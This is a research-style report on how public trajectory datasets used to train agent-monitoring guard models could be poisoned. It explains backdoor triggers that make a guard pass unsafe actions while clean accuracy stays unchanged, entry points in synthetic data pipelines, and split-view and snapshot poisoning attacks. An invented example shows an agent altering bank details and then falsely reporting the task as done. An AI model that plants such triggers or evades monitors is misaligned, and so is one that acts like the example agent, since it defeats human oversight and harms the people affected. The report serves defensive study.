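# Poisoning Risks in Openly Shared Safety Datasets Used to Train Agent Monitors

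## Agent monitors, their training data and what poisoning means

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a command-line shell or an email account. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent more broadly as software that receives information from its environment and takes self-directed actions towards a goal that someone else has set. Because an agent acts as well as answers, its mistakes can delete files, leak passwords or move money. Developers therefore increasingly add an agent monitor, a second system that reads what the agent does and flags or stops unsafe behaviour. Some monitors contain a model trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, and some of these examples are in public datasets. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting such examples so that a model trained on them makes the errors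 the attacker wants.

Monitors are already in everyday use. In August 2026, Anthropic turned one on by default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on most individual and team plans. Before the change, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI has run a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding sessions, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported.

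### Trajectories and guard models

A monitor reads a trajectory, which is the record of an agent's run: the request, the agent's actions and what the tools returned. Suppose a company asks an agent to sort the month's invoices by supplier. An invented trajectory might go like this:

1. The agent opens the shared mailbox and finds twelve invoices.
2. It reads each one and notes the supplier and the amount.
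3. One invoice turns out to contain a line asking the reader to change that supplier's bank details in the payments system.
4. The agent files all twelve, leaves the bank details alone and tells the user about the odd request.

A reviewer would label this trajectory safe. Suppose that in the last step the agent instead files the invoices, changes the bank details and reports that the sorting is done. The label would then be unsafe, even though the request and the first three steps are the same and the closing message looks ordinary.

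*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, splits a trajectory into steps, each made of an action and the observation that follows it, and labels the whole trajectory unsafe if at least one step shows unsafe behaviour. If the agent notices an attack and declines to follow it, the trajectory still counts as safe. The label has to cover the whole trajectory because, as *BraveGuard* (2026) points out, the safety of one action may depend on which files the agent opened earlier or what a tool returned. For example, changing a supplier's bank details is routine work if the user asked for it.

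The guard model is the trained model inside a monitor that applies the label. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes it as a function that takes the task and the trajectory so far and returns a judgement of whether the run is safe, sometimes with guidance for the agent. Older guard models judged chat messages, and they do badly on agents. *AgentDoG* found that the chat guard LlamaGuard3-8B caught 6.8% of the unsafe trajectories in ATBench, a test set of 500 trajectories. Researchers build collections of labelled trajectories because of results like this.

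Some monitors do not depend on such a collection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the monitor in Claude Code runs on a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, which follows a written template with more than twenty default rules about what to block. Corrupting a public set of trajectories would not affect a monitor of this design unless the general-purpose model had itself been trained on that set. The risk therefore applies to guard models whose developers train them on shared data.

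### How labels become judgement

Most of that training is supervised fine-tuning, which means taking a model that already understands language and adjusting it on examples of one task. The training program shows the model a trajectory, and the model gives a probability to each possible label. The program then nudges the model's internal numbers so that the label recorded in the dataset becomes more probable, and repeats this across the whole collection. *AgentDoG* gives the quantity that the procedure minimises:

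$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a trajectory, $y_i$ is its recorded label and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to that label. A trajectory adds about 0.1 to the total if the model gives its recorded label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gives it 0.1, so training adjusts the model most on examples where it disagrees with the dataset. The formula has no term for whether a label is correct, so whoever shapes the examples and labels also shapes the guard's judgement. If someone marks the second invoice trajectory safe, for example, training pushes the model towards calling it safe.

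Fine-tuning a small Qwen3 model on AgentDoG's corpus, which other models wrote, raised the share of unsafe trajectories it caught in ATBench from 52.8% to 95.6%. ATBench comes from the same process as the training data, though with different tools, so this result may overstate the improvement. But the share also rose on ASSE-Safety, a test set from another group, from 33.1% to 77.3%.

Some newer guards are trained differently. For example, *JANUS* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from scores which ones were better. The choice of training examples presumably still matters, but findings about supervised fine-tuning apply less directly.

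### What separates poisoning from other faults

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies examples. The victim then trains the model as usual. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes this from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. An attacker who can only contribute to a public dataset is limited to data poisoning.

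Label noise is the ordinary disagreement and error found in any labelled dataset, and safety datasets have a lot of it. Three people who independently judged the safety of 84 agent actions for *AURA-Eval* (2026) agreed unanimously on 70. Four AI models from different families disagreed on 227 of the 500 trajectories in *ATBench* (2026). More detailed labels are even less reliable. When two of ATBench's annotators labelled how the agent had failed in 50 unsafe trajectories, one matched the official label on 35 and the other on 30. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two AI annotators disagreed on 10–20% of the items in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

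Honest errors, or noise, mostly scatter or follow the annotators' biases, while a poisoner deliberately targets one kind of harm or one feature of the input. This difference is hard to see from the data alone. If reviewers dispute a tenth of the labels in a corpus of 10,000 trajectories, a hundred deliberate mislabels would sit among a thousand honest disputes, so finding one doubtful label is almost no evidence of poisoning.

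Accidental bias comes closer to poisoning because it teaches the model a consistent wrong rule. In WildGuardMix, a public training set for chat guards, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled harmless, and *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found signs that guards had learned to associate refusals with harmlessness. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a similar accident in datasets meant to teach agents to resist attacks. Certain words appear mostly in the attack examples, so the trained agents refuse harmless text that contains them. A poisoner tries to create the same kind of unjustified link between a feature and a label, but accidental links are unplanned and, at first, nobody knows how to exploit them. NIST cites a proof that defenders cannot distinguish planted links from natural ones without assuming something about the attack.

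An attacker can also leave the training data alone and mislead the finished model at run time with a crafted input, which security researchers call evasion. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) excludes evasion from its survey of poisoning because it happens only once the model is in use. Evasion and poisoning also need different remedies. Claude Code's monitor never sees the agent's own prose or the output of its tools, so text in either cannot mislead it into approving an action. That helps against persuasion at run time, but it does not remove a fault that a monitor learned in training.

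### What a poisoner can aim for

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make the model worse at everything. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples wrong labels. NIST notes that label flipping may require a large share of the data to do serious harm, and that such attacks usually show up in standard performance figures. A developer who sees a guard score badly will not deploy it, so an attacker who wants the guard to miss harms gains little this way.

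A poisoner may instead want false alarms. In the classic example, researchers in 2008 attacked the email filter SpamBayes by putting many words from legitimate emails into training messages labelled spam. The filter then gave legitimate mail higher spam scores. A guard model corrupted like this would block ordinary work until its operators loosened it or turned it off. Operators can tolerate few false alarms. Claude Code's monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions in real traffic, and Anthropic says even this rate would be a serious usability problem if each mistake ended the session.

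A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A guard with a backdoor would still catch changed bank details, leaked passwords and deleted files, but would call the same acts safe whenever the trigger was present. The attacker has to poison the training data and later get the trigger into the input. The second step may not be hard if the agent reads strangers' emails and web pages.

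### Four measures, and why accuracy hides a backdoor

Researchers describe these attacks with a few ratios. The first three definitions below follow Fendley and colleagues, and the last follows Anthropic, all restated in terms of trajectories.

$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{\text{poisoned training examples}}{\text{all training examples}}$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{test inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's label}}{\text{all test inputs with the trigger}}$$

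$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{correctly labelled test inputs without the trigger}}{\text{all test inputs without the trigger}}$$

$$\text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe trajectories labelled safe}}{\text{all unsafe trajectories}}$$

If the attacker wants unsafe trajectories to pass as safe, the attack success rate is the false negative rate on unsafe trajectories that contain the trigger. This rate needs to be compared with a baseline, because unpoisoned monitors also miss unsafe trajectories. For example, Claude Code's monitor let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

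Suppose a test set has 1,000 trajectories, half of them unsafe and none containing the trigger. A guard without a backdoor misses 25 unsafe trajectories and raises 45 false alarms, so it classifies 930 correctly. A backdoored guard that behaves identically when the trigger is absent also classifies 930 correctly. The two guards' results differ only on a separate set of 200 unsafe trajectories that contain the trigger.

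| | Honest guard | Backdoored guard |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (1,000 trajectories) | 93% | 93% |
| False negative rate (500 unsafe trajectories) | 5% | 5% |
| Share missed of 200 unsafe trajectories with the trigger | 5% | 95% |

Nobody can build that separate set without knowing or guessing the trigger. Suppose ten of the 1,000 trajectories happened to be unsafe and contain the trigger, and the backdoored guard missed all ten while the clean guard caught them. The backdoored guard would score 92% instead of 93%. That difference would be hard to distinguish from chance variation, which is about 0.8 points in a test of this size.

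Real experiments come close to this idealised picture. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and corrupted 400 of them (5%). With logistic regression, a standard method, flipping the labels at random cut accuracy from 90.05% to 87.65%. A backdoor at the same poisoning rate left accuracy at 90.10% and succeeded on 98.6% of the images carrying the trigger. The contrast was less clear in some other results. A random forest lost barely half a point of accuracy to the flipped labels, and on a harder set of images a backdoor at a 20% poisoning rate lowered one classifier's accuracy by 3.3 points.

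*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) shows the same pattern in models closer to the guard model. It fine-tuned two language models to sort security alerts into malicious and benign, using data poisoned so that alerts about one particular user would be classified as benign. The user's identity was the trigger. Both models scored 82.7% overall and called every malicious alert from that user benign. One model had scored 96% when trained on clean data, so a developer with a clean version for comparison would have noticed the 13-point drop. The other had scored only 86% on clean data and already misjudged 71% of the target user's alerts, so its 100% failure rate after poisoning is weaker evidence of the attack's effect.

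### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about poisoned trajectory collections rests on four claims:

1. Access: outsiders can get content into the data from which guard models learn.
2. Sufficiency: a small amount of poisoned content is enough to plant the fault.
3. Concealment: the content passes whatever inspection the data and the trained model receive.
4. Consequence: the resulting errors matter, because the guard misses harms that nothing else stops.

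The argument depends on all of these premises. If an attacker had to write a third of a corpus, open access would hardly matter, and a backdoor in a guard that nobody relies on would do little damage. Some of the premises are also hard to satisfy together, since adding more poison makes an attack more reliable but easier to find.

The evidence for each comes largely from other kinds of model. On access, *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that some of the data developers use to refine models is public, so certain attacks need no insider, but it discusses language models in general. Much of what researchers know about sufficiency and concealment comes from image classifiers, spam filters, malware detectors and chat models. A guard model is built like a chat model and gives a one-word verdict like a spam filter, but its input can be longer than an image classifier's. The digit classifiers read 784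 pixels, whereas an ATBench trajectory averages about nine turns of requests, tool calls and tool output. A longer input has more places to put a trigger, but it may also make any single trigger harder for the model to learn. The image experiments don't show which effect is larger.

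## How open collections of risky agent trajectories are made

How someone could poison a dataset depends on who or what writes the data. In the largest recent risk-trajectory corpora (datasets of agent trajectories labelled safe or unsafe, used to train or test guard models), other models generate almost everything. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, give two reasons for generating data this way. Records of agents doing harm are rare, differ between systems and seldom become public. Labelling them is also expensive, because an expert has to read a long run and find the step where it went wrong.

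Synthetic trajectories cost little to make. Huang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 could write one for less than two US cents in September 2025, so 20,000 would cost under $400. Making them also doesn't require letting an agent delete real files. In the pipeline behind *JANUS*, for example, one model acted as the agent, another made up what each tool returned, and a third rejected runs that didn't fit the plan. GPT-5.5 then labelled all 75,180 training examples.

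### AuraGen: adding a risk to a safe run

Huang and colleagues built AuraGen, a generator (a model or pipeline that writes synthetic trajectories and their labels). They used it to write about 20,000 trajectories and trained a guard model, Safiron, on data from AuraGen. Safiron reads an agent's plan before the agent acts, so these trajectories are lists of intended tool calls with no tool outputs. AuraGen makes them in three stages.

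The first stage produces a safe run from a metadata profile, which describes the environment, its tools and any constraints on the task. An open model, Mixtral-8x22B, uses this profile to write a plausible user request and a sequence of actions that fulfils it harmlessly. The profiles come partly from the GPT Store, OpenAI's catalogue of customised chatbots, and partly from websites that list servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. The team collected tool information from the MCP sites automatically and rebuilt the GPT Store tools by hand from their descriptions. Mixtral then polished the profiles, and people checked them.

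The second stage adds a risk:

$$T_{\text{risk}} = G_{\text{inject}}(M, q, T_{\text{benign}}, r, S)$$

Here $G_{\text{inject}}$ is a model that rewrites the safe run $T_{\text{benign}}$, given the profile $M$ and the user's request $q$. The risk $r$ comes from a fixed list of eight, which includes privacy violations, financial loss and unauthorised actions. The strategy $S$ is one of four, and each accounts for about a quarter of the injected risks. For the invoice-sorting agent of the previous section, they might work like this:

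- *Single-step perturbation* changes one action. The agent sorts the invoices but saves one of them in a public folder.
- *Multi-step corruption* replaces several consecutive actions. The agent opens a supplier's record, edits the bank details and approves its own edit.
- *New branch diversion* cuts the run short and gives it a harmful ending. The agent stops sorting and emails the invoices to a stranger.
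- *Bridged branch diversion* replaces the middle of the run but keeps the original last action. The agent changes the bank details and then reports that the sorting is done.

The third stage filters the results, since changing one action can make the later ones impossible. A reward model, meaning a model trained to score outputs, marks each risky trajectory from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

- *Causal consistency*: the new actions fit logically into the sequence.
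- *Postcondition continuity*: they leave the system in a state from which the next original action can still run.
- *Rationality*: an attacker would gain more from them than they cost.
- *Justification sufficiency*: a short explanation makes clear why the risk arises.
- *Risk matching*: the label fits better than the other seven would.

A small classifier then uses the five marks to keep or discard the trajectory. The marks depend on another company's model, because Huang and colleagues trained the reward model on 300 of the 1,700 trajectories they had DeepSeek-R1 score. In a pilot study, correlations between DeepSeek-R1's scores and human scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.88, depending on the dimension and the group. Filtering improved accuracy modestly. In a trial with 4,000 training examples, a guard trained on unfiltered data classified 93.9% of test cases correctly, compared with 95.1% for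 a guard trained on data filtered by the classifier.

This filter might remove crude poisoning, such as an incoherent trajectory or an obviously wrong risk label. But all five dimensions concern whether a single injected risk is believable and correctly named, while a backdoor is a pattern across many examples, each of which could score well. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the reward model also scores only trajectories with an injected risk. Other trajectories are labelled harmless because the first stage was supposed to make them so, and someone who wanted a guard to miss harms would put unsafe behaviour under that label.

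The mix of examples mattered more than their number. When Huang and colleagues changed the ratio of harmless to harmful examples from 3:1 to 1:4, the share of harmful plans the guard caught rose by 15 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to 10,000 often raised it by only two to five points.

### AgentDoG: building a run around a risk

AgentDoG's pipeline first selects a risk, then generates a trajectory around it. The first version, *AgentDoG*, synthesised over 100,000 trajectories using about 10,000 tool definitions, most of them from the public collections ToolBench and ToolAlpaca. Automatic checks kept about 52% of what the pipeline generated. *AgentDoG 1.5* (May 2026) uses a similar pipeline but ends with about 1,000 training examples.

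The pipeline begins planning by drawing at random from each part of a three-part taxonomy. One part lists sources of risk, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, another lists ways the agent fails, such as acting without confirmation, and the last lists the resulting harms, such as financial loss. The pipeline also draws a set of candidate tools and sets whether the agent will fall for the risk or handle it properly. A planner then writes a sketch containing the user's task, the chosen tools, the sequence of steps and the point where the risk appears.

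The synthesis stage turns the sketch into a full record with user messages, tool calls and tool outputs. One sketch can produce both a safe and an unsafe version, which differ in how the agent handles the risk. The pipeline therefore sets the label before it generates the trajectory, and must check whether the two match. A rule-based checker rejects malformed tool calls and values of the wrong type. A model then checks whether the trajectory is plausible and whether the agent's behaviour supports the planned label.

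GPT-5.4 then writes a rationale for each surviving trajectory, a step-by-step explanation that leads from the evidence to the verdict. The guard learns to write such an explanation before giving its own verdict. This changes what training copies. In the formula from the previous section, the target $y_i$ was a one-word label. Here it is a passage of text that ends in a label, and the loss sums over all of its tokens (word fragments):

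$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Most of the tokens $y_t$ come from GPT-5.4, so the guard learns how to reason about risk from a model the team doesn't control.

Finally, the team removes some examples of overrepresented risks and keeps those with the highest influence score, an estimate of how much each example would improve the guard. Before this cut, the pool covers 15 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 kinds of harm, which makes 3,465 possible combinations, so a set of 1,000 examples can't include most of them. If half the examples in the set were unsafe and spread evenly across the kinds of harm, each kind would have about 45 examples.

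A poisoned example would have to pass a selection process that rejects most candidates. But because the final set is small, one that passed would make up 0.1% of the training data, compared with 0.001% in a corpus of 100,000, and few unpoisoned examples of the same harm would contradict it.

### People, merged datasets and recorded runs

Some collections rely on people, on other datasets or on real software. R-Judge is a small benchmark of 569 multi-turn cases in 27 scenarios, with human annotators describing what went wrong in the unsafe ones. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) praises its annotation but notes that many cases are short, with an average of two or three turns, and that some come from earlier agent-safety sources.

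Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, built GuardSet mostly from existing data, merging more than 55 public datasets into about 208,000 user queries labelled harmful or harmless. The queries are chat messages, not trajectories, but the method would work for trajectories too. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an explanation for each example, GPT-4o-mini discarded examples whose explanation and label disagreed, and people checked samples. Two parts of one dataset, WildJailbreak, supply 70,000 of the 200,314 training examples, or 35%. Some smaller parts consist of jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) that researchers collected from strangers.

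*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, used 74 open models to write its data. The team gave them definitions of 185 risks, and each model wrote pairs of a risky text and a harmless lookalike. A Qwen3.5 model labelled every text, and the pipeline dropped those whose label differed from the intended one. The 74 models then wrote more texts, using the remaining risky ones as examples. After the texts were translated into 132 more languages, a larger Qwen3.5 model relabelled them all, and the pipeline again dropped those whose labels disagreed. This left about 935,000 user queries and 274,000 agent responses, all single messages because the guard judges one turn at a time.

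The team balanced the second round across 74 generators, so no single model should supply much more than about 1.4% of it. This limits the faults that one bad generator could introduce directly, but its faults could still spread indirectly because its texts could serve as examples for the other 73.

*Safactory* (2025), from the Shanghai laboratory behind AgentDoG, describes SATraj-OS, a collection of recorded runs in which agents operate a desktop computer environment. It contains 10,496 runs with 158,196 steps, and each record can include the instructions, the agent's actions, screenshots and the outcome. Some tasks are ordinary office work, and others expose the agent to phishing pages, deceptive pop-ups or malicious scripts. The tool outputs come from real programs rather than a model, though people designed the tasks and the traps. The laboratory intended the collection mainly for training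 agents, so a team that wanted to train a guard on it would need to turn task outcomes into safety labels.

### Which training sets and generators are public

A poisoned training set can spread to other teams only if they can obtain it, so a public test set alone is little evidence of this risk. GuardSet and SATraj-OS are the clearest cases of public training data. Their developers announced both releases, with SATraj-OS on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets.

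The other cases are less clear. Both AgentDoG papers state in their abstracts that "all models and datasets are openly released". But the first paper's list of contributions includes only the guard models and the test set, ATBench, so readers can't tell from this whether the 100,000 training trajectories were released. Ant Group announces four SingGuard models in its abstract but doesn't mention the training data. It did publish its prompts and the names of its 74 generators, all open models, so others could produce a similar corpus.

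AuraGen's makers announced the release of their test set, Pre-Exec Bench, and they link to a code repository and a model. Some version of their training data has apparently reached others, because Hong and colleagues report training on a file called Safiron.jsonl. Mixtral, which generated AuraGen's trajectories, is open. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which generated rationales and labels for AgentDoG 1.5 and JANUS, are closed models that outsiders can query but not inspect.

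Benchmarks made for testing are sometimes used for training too. Hong and colleagues split R-Judge, Pre-Exec Bench and a third benchmark, ASSEBench, into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. A fault in a public benchmark can therefore end up in a guard even if the benchmark's makers never intended it for training.

### Where outside content enters

The table lists where these datasets include content the team did not write or depend on decisions it did not make alone. The last column covers what published papers usually report, though teams may keep fuller records internally.

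| Entry point | Who controls it | What record the papers usually give |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Whoever published the tool or server. The team chooses which to include | Names of the source collections and the number of tools |
| Risk taxonomy | The team, sometimes building on public security guidelines | The list of categories with definitions |
| Generator model | The model's developer. The team writes the prompts | The model's name, sometimes with the prompts |
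| Checking model | The model's developer, or the team if it trains its own on another model's scores | The model's name and criteria, sometimes with the share of examples that passed |
| Rationale model | The model's developer, often a company that offers it only as an online service | The model's name, sometimes with the prompt |
| Merged datasets | The original maintainers and everyone who contributed to them | Each dataset's name, a citation and the number of examples taken |
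| Human annotators | The team that recruits them | The number of reviewers and the procedure |

Outsiders can most easily add text through tool descriptions and merged datasets. The pool for AgentDoG 1.5 covers 5,973 tools and MCP servers, and the guard's input includes descriptions of the available tools along with each trajectory. Wording from an outside tool could therefore reach the guard's training input without any model repeating it. It is unclear how much of that wording survives. The team behind the first AgentDoG converted its tool definitions to a common format, and people checked AuraGen's profiles after Mixtral had polished them. Both steps might remove planted text, although neither team designed them for that.

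The records for these two entry points are incomplete. Huang and colleagues gave several of AuraGen's platforms generic names to avoid copyright and commercial problems, so a real travel-booking provider became a "traveling ticket purchase platform". This precaution is sensible, but it makes a suspicious scenario harder to trace to its source. GuardSet's list of source datasets is unusually detailed, with a count for each one. But it has no version numbers or checksums (short codes that change if a file changes), so a reader can't confirm which copy the team used.

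A model developer is a less likely attacker, but one model can affect several datasets. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the scores for AuraGen's filter, wrote GuardSet's explanations and helped to write Pre-Exec Bench. A later version votes on the labels of SingGuard's test sets. AuraGen and GuardSet also share several authors, so combining them would not give a user two independent sources.

Outsiders have the least direct control over the taxonomy, but an accidental gap in it can do similar damage. A pipeline that draws every risk from a list will produce examples of a missing risk only by chance. The AgentDoG team had to extend its list for newer agents such as Codex and OpenClaw, adding categories like bypassed approvals and compromised plug-ins.

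The evidence suggests that outsiders have limited access to these pipelines. They usually write material used to make the trajectories rather than the labelled trajectories themselves, and models and filters then rework most of that material.

### When the test comes from the same pipeline

ATBench shares a pipeline with AgentDoG's training data, so one fault can affect both and keep the test from exposing a badly trained guard. Suppose the pipeline wrongly labelled one kind of harm safe, and 100 of 500 truly unsafe test trajectories contained it. The guard would have learned to call this harm safe, so its answers on all 100 would match the test labels and be scored as correct. If it missed 20 of the other 400, its reported false negative rate would be 5%, but the real rate would be 120 out of 500, or 24%.

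For ATBench, four AI models voted on how to label each of the original 500 trajectories, and they disagreed on 227. Two researchers independently reviewed each of those 227, and a third settled any dispute. For the 273 unanimous cases, people checked a random 20%, or about 55, and confirmed all of those labels. No person had checked the other 218 or so at this stage. Even with no errors in the sample, about a dozen of the 273 labels could still be wrong.

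These checks make it unlikely that a single faulty checking model decided many of the labels, but they cannot add a kind of harm that the pipeline never produced. Because ATBench uses a separate library of 2,292 tools, it is a good test of whether a guard can cope with new tools, but it would not reveal a fault tied to the description of a particular training tool.

Published scores give mixed evidence on whether guards have an unfair advantage on tests that resemble their training data. On an enlarged ATBench of 1,000 trajectories, the standard 4-billion-parameter version of *AgentDoG 1.5* classified 72.4% correctly, against 73.7% for GPT-5.4. On R-Judge, which another group made, the figures were 92.2% and 93.3%. The guard trailed by about a point on both, so these scores show no clear advantage on ATBench. However, a variant called 4B-U beat GPT-5.4 by 4.7 points on ATBench and trailed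 it by 2.9 on R-Judge.

Safiron's training data overlaps more closely with its benchmark, Pre-Exec Bench. Eight open models wrote the benchmark's trajectories, including Mixtral-8x22B, which also wrote Safiron's training data. Both sets use the same four ways of injecting a risk. All three reviewers had to approve each test case, which should remove many bad labels. Huang and colleagues describe the benchmark as strictly held out from training and model selection, yet they trained AuraGen's keep-or-discard classifier on about 1,400 decisions that reviewers made while building the benchmark. The leak probably had little effect on detection, since simple cut-offs on the reward model's scores reached about 94.8% accuracy without those decisions, compared with 95.1% for the classifier.

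The design that Safiron's training data shares with Pre-Exec Bench may matter more. The final Safiron classified 94.9% of the benchmark correctly. GPT-5 classified only 42.5% correctly because it flagged most of the harmless plans as well as 99% of the harmful ones. GPT-5 may be overcautious, but Safiron had also been trained on thousands of examples of what this pipeline labels harmless, and GPT-5 presumably had not.

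SingGuard's main test sets come from the same four-stage process as its training data. For the tests, the team used different prompts, removed near-duplicates of training examples and required at least four of seven models to agree on each label. Two of those seven models had already checked the training data, and three are Qwen models, as is the guard. Every SingGuard model scored at least 94% on F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are truly risky with the share of risky items that the guard flags. The largest model scored 91.3% on a test that the team adapted from five outside benchmarks. The drop is fairly small, but 158 of the 562 original examples in the outside test came from ATBench, which was also made with a synthetic pipeline.

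Huang and colleagues tested Safiron on harmful trajectories made by people. Two experts edited safe trajectories by hand to make them harmful, 50 for each of two multi-agent systems. With a component that converts different record formats, Safiron classified more than 90% of cases correctly. Because people injected these risks, the result is better evidence that Safiron learned more than the habits of the models that injected the risks in its training data. But the test is small, and AuraGen generated the safe trajectories that the experts edited.

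## How a public dataset can change between inspection and use

Outsiders can add content to a corpus while a team is making it, and they may also be able to do so after it is published. If the data can change between the day someone checks it and the day someone else trains on it, the check offers little protection. The best evidence comes from web images and Wikipedia. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier research on poisoning had mostly assumed that the attacker could already modify the data. They asked whether an outsider could get content into a real dataset, and found two ways to do it.

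### Lists of web addresses

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and don't include the images. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption. Maintainers publish lists because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the list was published.

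This allows split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues' term for an attack in which the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address. Suppose a hobbyist's website hosted 200 photographs of birds when the maintainers made their list. The hobbyist later stops paying for the domain name, and a stranger buys it. From then on, everyone who downloads the dataset receives whatever images the stranger puts at those 200 addresses, paired with the original captions. Checking the list would not reveal the change, because the list itself is the same as before.

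Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and then checked which expired domains were for sale. The last column of the table gives the minimum share of images that an attacker could have controlled by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most images per dollar.

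| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
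| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

The older datasets generally had more expired domains, but even a new one was vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already expired when it was released. On that day, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images. At July 2023 prices, even $60 a year would have paid for domains hosting at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively.

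The attack only affects people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the expired domains. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each one and logged the incoming requests, answering them with an error message instead of an image. After filtering out ordinary web crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. CC-3M still had at least 29 of these downloads a month, although it was at least four years old by then.

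The buyer of a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are part of the list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this limit would protect a model by replacing images in their own copy of LAION-400M and leaving the captions alone. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter wrongly flag an image as explicit succeeded more than 90% of the time. A contributor to a trajectory corpus may similarly be able to write a tool's description but not choose the safe or unsafe label. The experiment suggests that an attacker doesn't always need to control the labels, although image-caption models learn quite differently from guard models.

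Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M, the only such domain belonged to a speculator showing adverts. In LAION-400M, about 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image, so the team examined a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing that looked malicious.

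### Edits timed for a snapshot

Developers usually train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia made at set times. Anyone can edit a page, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in a snapshot. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker changes a page just before the snapshot process copies it. Volunteers then repair the live page, but the bad text stays in the snapshot.

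In 2022, English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the process would reach a given page. They also studied 18 months of past edits and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the bad edit. They combined the two findings to estimate the share of malicious edits that a snapshot would capture:

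$$\text{share captured} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} b_i \,(1 - r_i)$$

Here $D$ is the set of articles, $b_i$ is 1 if the edit to article $i$ comes before the copy and 0 if it comes too late, and $r_i$ is the probability that someone reverts the edit before the copy. An earlier edit is more likely to be in time, but volunteers also have longer to revert it. The best compromise between the two gave a result of 6.5%.

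The 6.5% figure is more useful as the average chance that a single well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot. Nobody could realistically corrupt 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, because the site limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive users. The estimate is cautious because Carlini and colleagues assumed the worst case for the attacker wherever they didn't know the exact copying time. An attacker interested in one topic could also try repeatedly on a few articles. The same calculation for 35 other languages gave a median of 8.2% and a range of 0.95% to 25.3%. These figures all come from records of past edits, because the team thought it would be unethical to vandalise pages as a test.

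### What has changed since

Six of the ten image datasets now publish hashes, a kind of checksum, for their images. The hashes help only if the downloading software checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes at the time of the study, but nearly all third-party download scripts for them ignored the hashes. Three more web datasets, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came out after Carlini and colleagues first released their findings, and none had hashes.

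Wikipedia's snapshot schedule has also changed. The mid-month run stopped in January 2026, according to Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker. Wikimedia has also marked its older snapshot format as deprecated. An attacker now has fewer snapshots to target, but a monthly snapshot taken at a predictable time would have the same weakness. The 6.5% estimate applies only to the old process.

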